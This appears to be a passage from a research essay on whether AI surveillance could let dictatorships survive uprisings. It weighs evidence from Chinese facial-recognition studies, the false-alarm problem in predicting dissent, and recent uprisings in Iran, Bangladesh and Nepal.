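The worldwide decline in the success of nonviolent campaigns began too early for AI to have started it. Campaigns began failing more often around 2010, or as early as 2001 by Chenoweth and Shay's dating. Cebul traces the wider backlash against democracy movements to the mid-2000s, when governments began using laws to cut off foreign funding and burden civic groups with paperwork. Even in 2021, Cebul and Pinckney thought that few regimes had matched China or Russia in using digital tools.

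One reply is that governments could already use older software to block websites, read messages and trace activists' contacts. Another is that AI could worsen a decline it didn't start. Both points are reasonable, but if most of the fall in success rates happened without AI, the fall is evidence that governments can defeat movements by other means and doesn't measure what AI adds.

The 2020 article is also awkward support for the claim about surveillance, because it attributed the decline mainly to changes in the movements. But some of the movements' weaknesses may result from repression, possibly including their reliance on digital organizing. A movement that organizes online and has few local branches is easier to watch, and it has less to fall back on when the police arrest its organizers or the government cuts off the internet. Digital organizing would then be a weakness largely because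 governments had learned to exploit it. This would plausibly reconcile Chenoweth's earlier and later accounts, but testing it would require comparing movements that faced similar surveillance and organized differently.

Whether AI will favor governments on balance is also uncertain. Truex interviewed Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, two political scientists who study Chinese censorship. Roberts expects AI to make surveillance more efficient and to reduce a government's dependence on human informants, who have interests of their own. But she expects activists to adapt, as they did to earlier methods of censorship. Pan points out that the software that sorts messages for the police also helps produce far more of them, so the work may not become easier overall.

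Roberts describes another weakness, identified by the researcher Eddie Yang. Where people censor themselves, a government has few examples of open dissent to train its software on. The software may then fail in a crisis such as an uprising, when people suddenly start saying what they think and the regime needs it most. A government could keep human censors in reserve, but it would then still depend on people.

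The claim about replacing soldiers is different because there is no past trend to test it against. Every regime in Chenoweth's data relied on people to use force. A fall in defections since 2010 would show that rulers had become better at keeping those people loyal, not that machines could replace them.

In Chenoweth's research, campaigns that faced a violent crackdown succeeded much more often when security forces defected, so movements would lose a great deal if machines replaced the people who might defect. The research does not cover how soon machines could police a city, or whether a ruler would trust them to.

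Rulers also depend on groups other than soldiers. Chenoweth told Harvard Magazine that if security forces are unlikely to defect, movements should concentrate on business leaders and others whose loyalty is weaker. In recent research, Chenoweth, Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking found that targeting such groups can set off a cascade of defections, even when few people take part. Cebul and Pinckney similarly advise activists to build ties with the engineers who run surveillance systems, because those engineers could become the most important defectors.

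Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests that a strike or a resignation would do a ruler little harm if AI did the work of officials, engineers and much of the economy, as well as policing. Until AI could do most of that work, a ruler with robot police would still need people to run the power stations, collect taxes and repair the robots, and those people could refuse.

A regime that no uprising could remove might still fall to a coup, a war or a struggle over the succession. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could help a regime survive those dangers too, but each of these claims is a further assumption that has to hold. Its estimate of less than 1 percent is for a much more extreme outcome than the one Chenoweth's data concern. A dictatorship in a single country could become safe from its own people without dominating much of the world or lasting for centuries, so that should be more likely.

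## Whether digital and AI surveillance stops uprisings: the evidence to 2026

The argument about lasting dictatorship depends on AI surveillance being able to stop uprisings before they threaten a ruler. Several studies of China link facial recognition to fewer local protests. However, these studies measure the number of protests or arrests rather than whether mass campaigns succeed, and large protests have broken out under heavy surveillance in China and Iran.

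### Facial recognition and local unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, examined whether unrest became less likely after Chinese police bought facial-recognition AI. They combined government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 episodes of unrest that news outlets reported between 2014 and 2020. They grouped both by prefecture, an administrative area that usually covers a city and its surroundings. One police department, in Heilongjiang Province, ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

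Comparing prefectures directly would be misleading, because police buy more of this technology after unrest. A restive city might therefore have a lot of facial recognition even if it works well. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local weather such as thunder and rain helps predict whether a prefecture will have unrest too. To avoid the problem with direct comparisons, the researchers tested whether weather that favors unrest had less effect where the police already had more facial recognition.

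The effect of such weather was about a quarter smaller in prefectures where the stock of police facial recognition was one standard deviation (a common measure of variation) larger. A similar increase in facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together cut the effect by at least half, but cameras alone made no clear difference. AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought made no significant difference either. This suggests the result doesn't merely reflect better-run local governments, which might buy more technology of every kind.

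The result is narrower than a one-quarter fall in unrest, because extra facial recognition made almost no difference in average weather. The estimate is also imprecise, since it was significant only at the loose 10 percent level in two of the four versions of the analysis. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, though the results were similar for each type. Unlike the weather, police purchases are not random, so prefectures that bought more facial recognition may have differed in unmeasured ways. The researchers do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

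*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for a conference in August 2026, uses 8.2 million street-view images to map cameras in Chinese cities and compares the map with 136,330 protests. Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras by themselves reduced protests only within about 200 meters, and some of those protests may have moved a few streets away. The paper proposes that facial recognition works differently, by letting the police find organizers before a protest grows. The city-level result is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the weather study, but both studies suggest that identifying people matters more than filming them.

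### Arrests and control over local staff

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied what the authorities do with such information. China's Golden Shield Project, a digital surveillance program for the police, reached different counties at different times. The first phase, which some areas finished by 2005, provided population databases, internet monitoring and identity checks at hotels and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a train ticket to Beijing, for example, the local police received an alert and sent officers to stop the trip. The second phase added street cameras.

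Xu compared changes in counties that had completed each phase with changes in counties that had not. After the first phase, public security spending rose by about 4 to 12 percent more, depending on the method. After the second, counties detained about 0.1 more political activists a year. The average was 0.13, so detentions nearly doubled. Welfare spending also grew more slowly in counties with the new systems. Xu argues that a government has to buy off everyone when it can't tell committed opponents from mildly unhappy citizens, and that surveillance lets it jail the committed opponents instead.

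By 2017 the difference in detentions had disappeared. The police may already have jailed most of the activists, or people may have learned to hide, but Xu could not tell which from the data. Much of the system was ordinary database and camera technology rather than AI.

Governments also use AI to watch their own staff. Chinese cities employ "grid workers", who monitor households, mediate disputes and report trouble. Some of them skip patrols or avoid risky confrontations, so cities now track their phones and make them upload live photos to prove they are on duty. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes research on this monitoring by Han Zhang of Brown University, whose team collected 51,611 government contracts. Cities that monitored grid workers digitally had a statistically significant drop in protests, but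 the center's summary does not say how large the drop was.

Writers on AI risk mostly worry that machines will replace people who might disobey, but in Zhang's study software makes it harder for those people to disobey quietly. Beraja and colleagues did find signs of replacement. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits went into desk jobs. Neither study covers orders to shoot at a crowd, the situation in which defection matters most in Chenoweth's account.

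### From fewer protests to fewer successful uprisings

Three of these four studies measure how often protests or other unrest occur, and Xu measures repression. None measures whether campaigns succeed. Many protests in China are about unpaid wages, land seizures or pollution, not who governs the country.

Chenoweth's data mostly leave out campaigns that the police stop early, so surveillance could stop many campaigns without lowering the recorded success rate. It might even raise the rate, if only the strongest campaigns lasted long enough to be counted. Surveillance could also lower the rate by helping the police arrest the leaders of campaigns already under way.

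The number of campaigns worldwide reached a record in the 2010s, which is evidence against surveillance having a strong worldwide preventive effect in that decade. There might have been even more campaigns without surveillance, though, and a worldwide count is weak evidence about China alone.

Protest has continued even in China, where the China Dissent Monitor has recorded more and more incidents while digital control has tightened (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026, *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*). This is compatible with the studies of facial recognition, since protests might have increased faster without the technology, but it shows that digital control is far from suppressing protest completely.

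The results from China may not carry over to other countries. Chinese surveillance also relies on neighborhood committees, local officials and community police stations, which another government cannot buy along with the cameras. Carrozza and colleagues nevertheless think aspiring autocrats may gain more from AI than established ones, because they can now buy systems that China took decades to build. Jennifer Pan raised the same possibility in her interview with Truex, but noted that whoever controls the AI models could cut those governments off.

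Surveillance can also change who protests without stopping protest altogether. Çetinkaya and Lubrani (2026), in *When Visibility Becomes a Liability*, found that people in Turkey, Serbia and Georgia kept protesting but hid their identities and organized in more scattered ways. Participation came to depend more on how much risk people could bear and how exposed they were socially. That could keep away officials, business owners and others with a lot to lose, which could weaken a movement even if its crowds stayed the same size.

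### The false-alarm problem

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) doubt that AI can reliably pick out future opponents from a whole population. They argue that real threats are so rare that even an accurate system will flag mostly innocent people. Lian is a research fellow at Chenoweth's Nonviolent Action Lab.

In their example, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans one million people, of whom ten are real threats. If it judges 99 percent of the threats and 99 percent of everyone else correctly, the numbers work out as follows:

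- It flags nearly all of the ten real threats.
- It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,990 people, which is about 10,000.
- Only about one flag in a thousand is therefore correct.

A government can adjust this by changing the threshold, the level of estimated risk at which the system flags someone. Raising the threshold flags fewer innocent people but misses more real threats. Suppose a higher threshold flags only one innocent person in 10,000 but catches just half of the threats. The police would then have about 105 names to check instead of 10,000, but would miss five of the ten real threats.

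Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that both kinds of error hurt governments politically, because false alarms create resentment and waste police time, while missed threats leave opponents free to organize. Governments may therefore tighten control and then loosen it abruptly when people react.

People also try to avoid detection by using coded language, leaving their phones at home or moving to private chats, which makes a model trained on last year's behavior less accurate. Local officials distort the data too, hiding unrest or exaggerating threats depending on whether their superiors want calm or vigilance.

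Protesters' attempts to evade surveillance don't always work. In Hong Kong in 2019, they used masks, umbrellas and lasers against cameras, but Cevallos (2025), in *How Autocrats Weaponize AI*, cites reports that AI identification still helped police arrest some of them. Cevallos also cites reports that Moscow's facial-recognition network helped police detain opponents of Vladimir Putin in 2021.

Fear of surveillance may matter as much as its accuracy. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that people censor themselves because they think the state can see everything, and that they do so less once they watch the system fail. This is plausible, but a government that makes mistakes can still frighten people, because someone who knows that the police often arrest the innocent has an extra reason to stay away from politics.

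### Why false alarms may not protect movements

Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate their case when they write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. Better AI can reduce the error rate, even though it can't make dissidents more common. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a million, the same scan would produce about one false alarm.

A second check could also reduce false alarms. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that human reviewers would create a bottleneck, but another AI model could cheaply read the messages and travel records of the 10,000 people. If it were also 99 percent accurate, about 100 innocent people would remain flagged alongside the ten threats, so roughly one flag in eleven would be correct. The second check would remove far fewer false alarms if both models relied on the same misleading data and therefore made the same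 mistakes.

The calculation also applies only when the police are searching for people they don't already suspect. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is much better at identifying someone already on file. Police who know a movement's organizers can track them without scanning everyone else. Molly Roberts sees China moving this way, by collecting data on people with a history of dissent and trying to stop them before they act. False alarms also matter less once a banned demonstration has begun, because the police want to identify nearly everyone in the crowd.

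A government may accept the false alarms. Pan told Truex that Chinese officials tolerate many of them to avoid missing any real threat. In her view, a backlash depends on how many people suffer. If most people notice only that street crime has fallen, they have little reason to object. The 10,000 innocent people in the example are 1 percent of the population, while China's lockdowns in 2022 disrupted daily life for a large share of the public.

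Roberts added that more accurate surveillance might cause less backlash and so become stronger. She also described a cycle in which people evade surveillance, the government responds with more of it, and some people eventually push back.

The false-alarm problem is therefore a good reason to doubt that a government could predict dissent across a whole population. It protects known organizers much less, and a movement may depend on them most in its early stages.

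### Uprisings since 2022

If surveillance fails to prevent an uprising, the ruler has to rely on force, which The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) describes as costlier and less effective than prevention.

During the pandemic, China's authorities gained an unusually direct means of control through a health code on each person's phone. A green, yellow or red code could determine whether someone was free to travel or even leave home. In 2022, officials in Henan Province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from traveling to a protest. That November, people in several cities nevertheless joined what became known as the White Paper protests, many holding up blank sheets of paper. Some criticized the political system as well as the lockdowns.

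Surveillance had not prevented the protests. On December 7 the government announced a sweeping relaxation of its pandemic rules, but it also detained or pressured some protesters. This kind of concession would not count as a success in Chenoweth's data. The protests also ended before anyone could learn whether soldiers would obey orders to fire on a large crowd.

Iran's government installed AI-equipped street cameras after the 2022 protests to identify women who broke the dress code, but many women continued to defy it. In January 2026, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people in all 31 provinces joined the largest protests since 1979. The cameras had not kept people at home, and the regime survived by shooting protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000, but the number is disputed and theirs is a high estimate.

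Enough of Iran's security forces obeyed for the crackdown to succeed. The regime also used foreign Shia militias, whose members probably had fewer ties to the protesters than Iranian soldiers did.

In Bangladesh, by contrast, the army did not save the government. The authorities cut off the internet in July 2024 as protests spread, but the protests continued. The night before Sheikh Hasina fled in August, army commanders decided that their troops would not fire on civilians.

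In September 2025, Nepal's government blocked major social media platforms, which helped start an uprising by young people days later. Police obeyed orders and killed at least 19 people on the first day of protests, but the prime minister resigned the next day. In Madagascar the following month, soldiers from an elite unit joined the protesters before the coup.

These cases cannot show how often surveillance works, because they exclude any uprisings it prevented. The three governments that fell also lacked surveillance on China's scale. But once mass protests had begun, the conduct of the security forces mattered more than surveillance. Iran's regime survived because enough armed men obeyed orders, while soldiers in Bangladesh and Madagascar refused to protect their governments. Obedience is not always enough, since Nepal's government fell even though its police had fired on the crowd.
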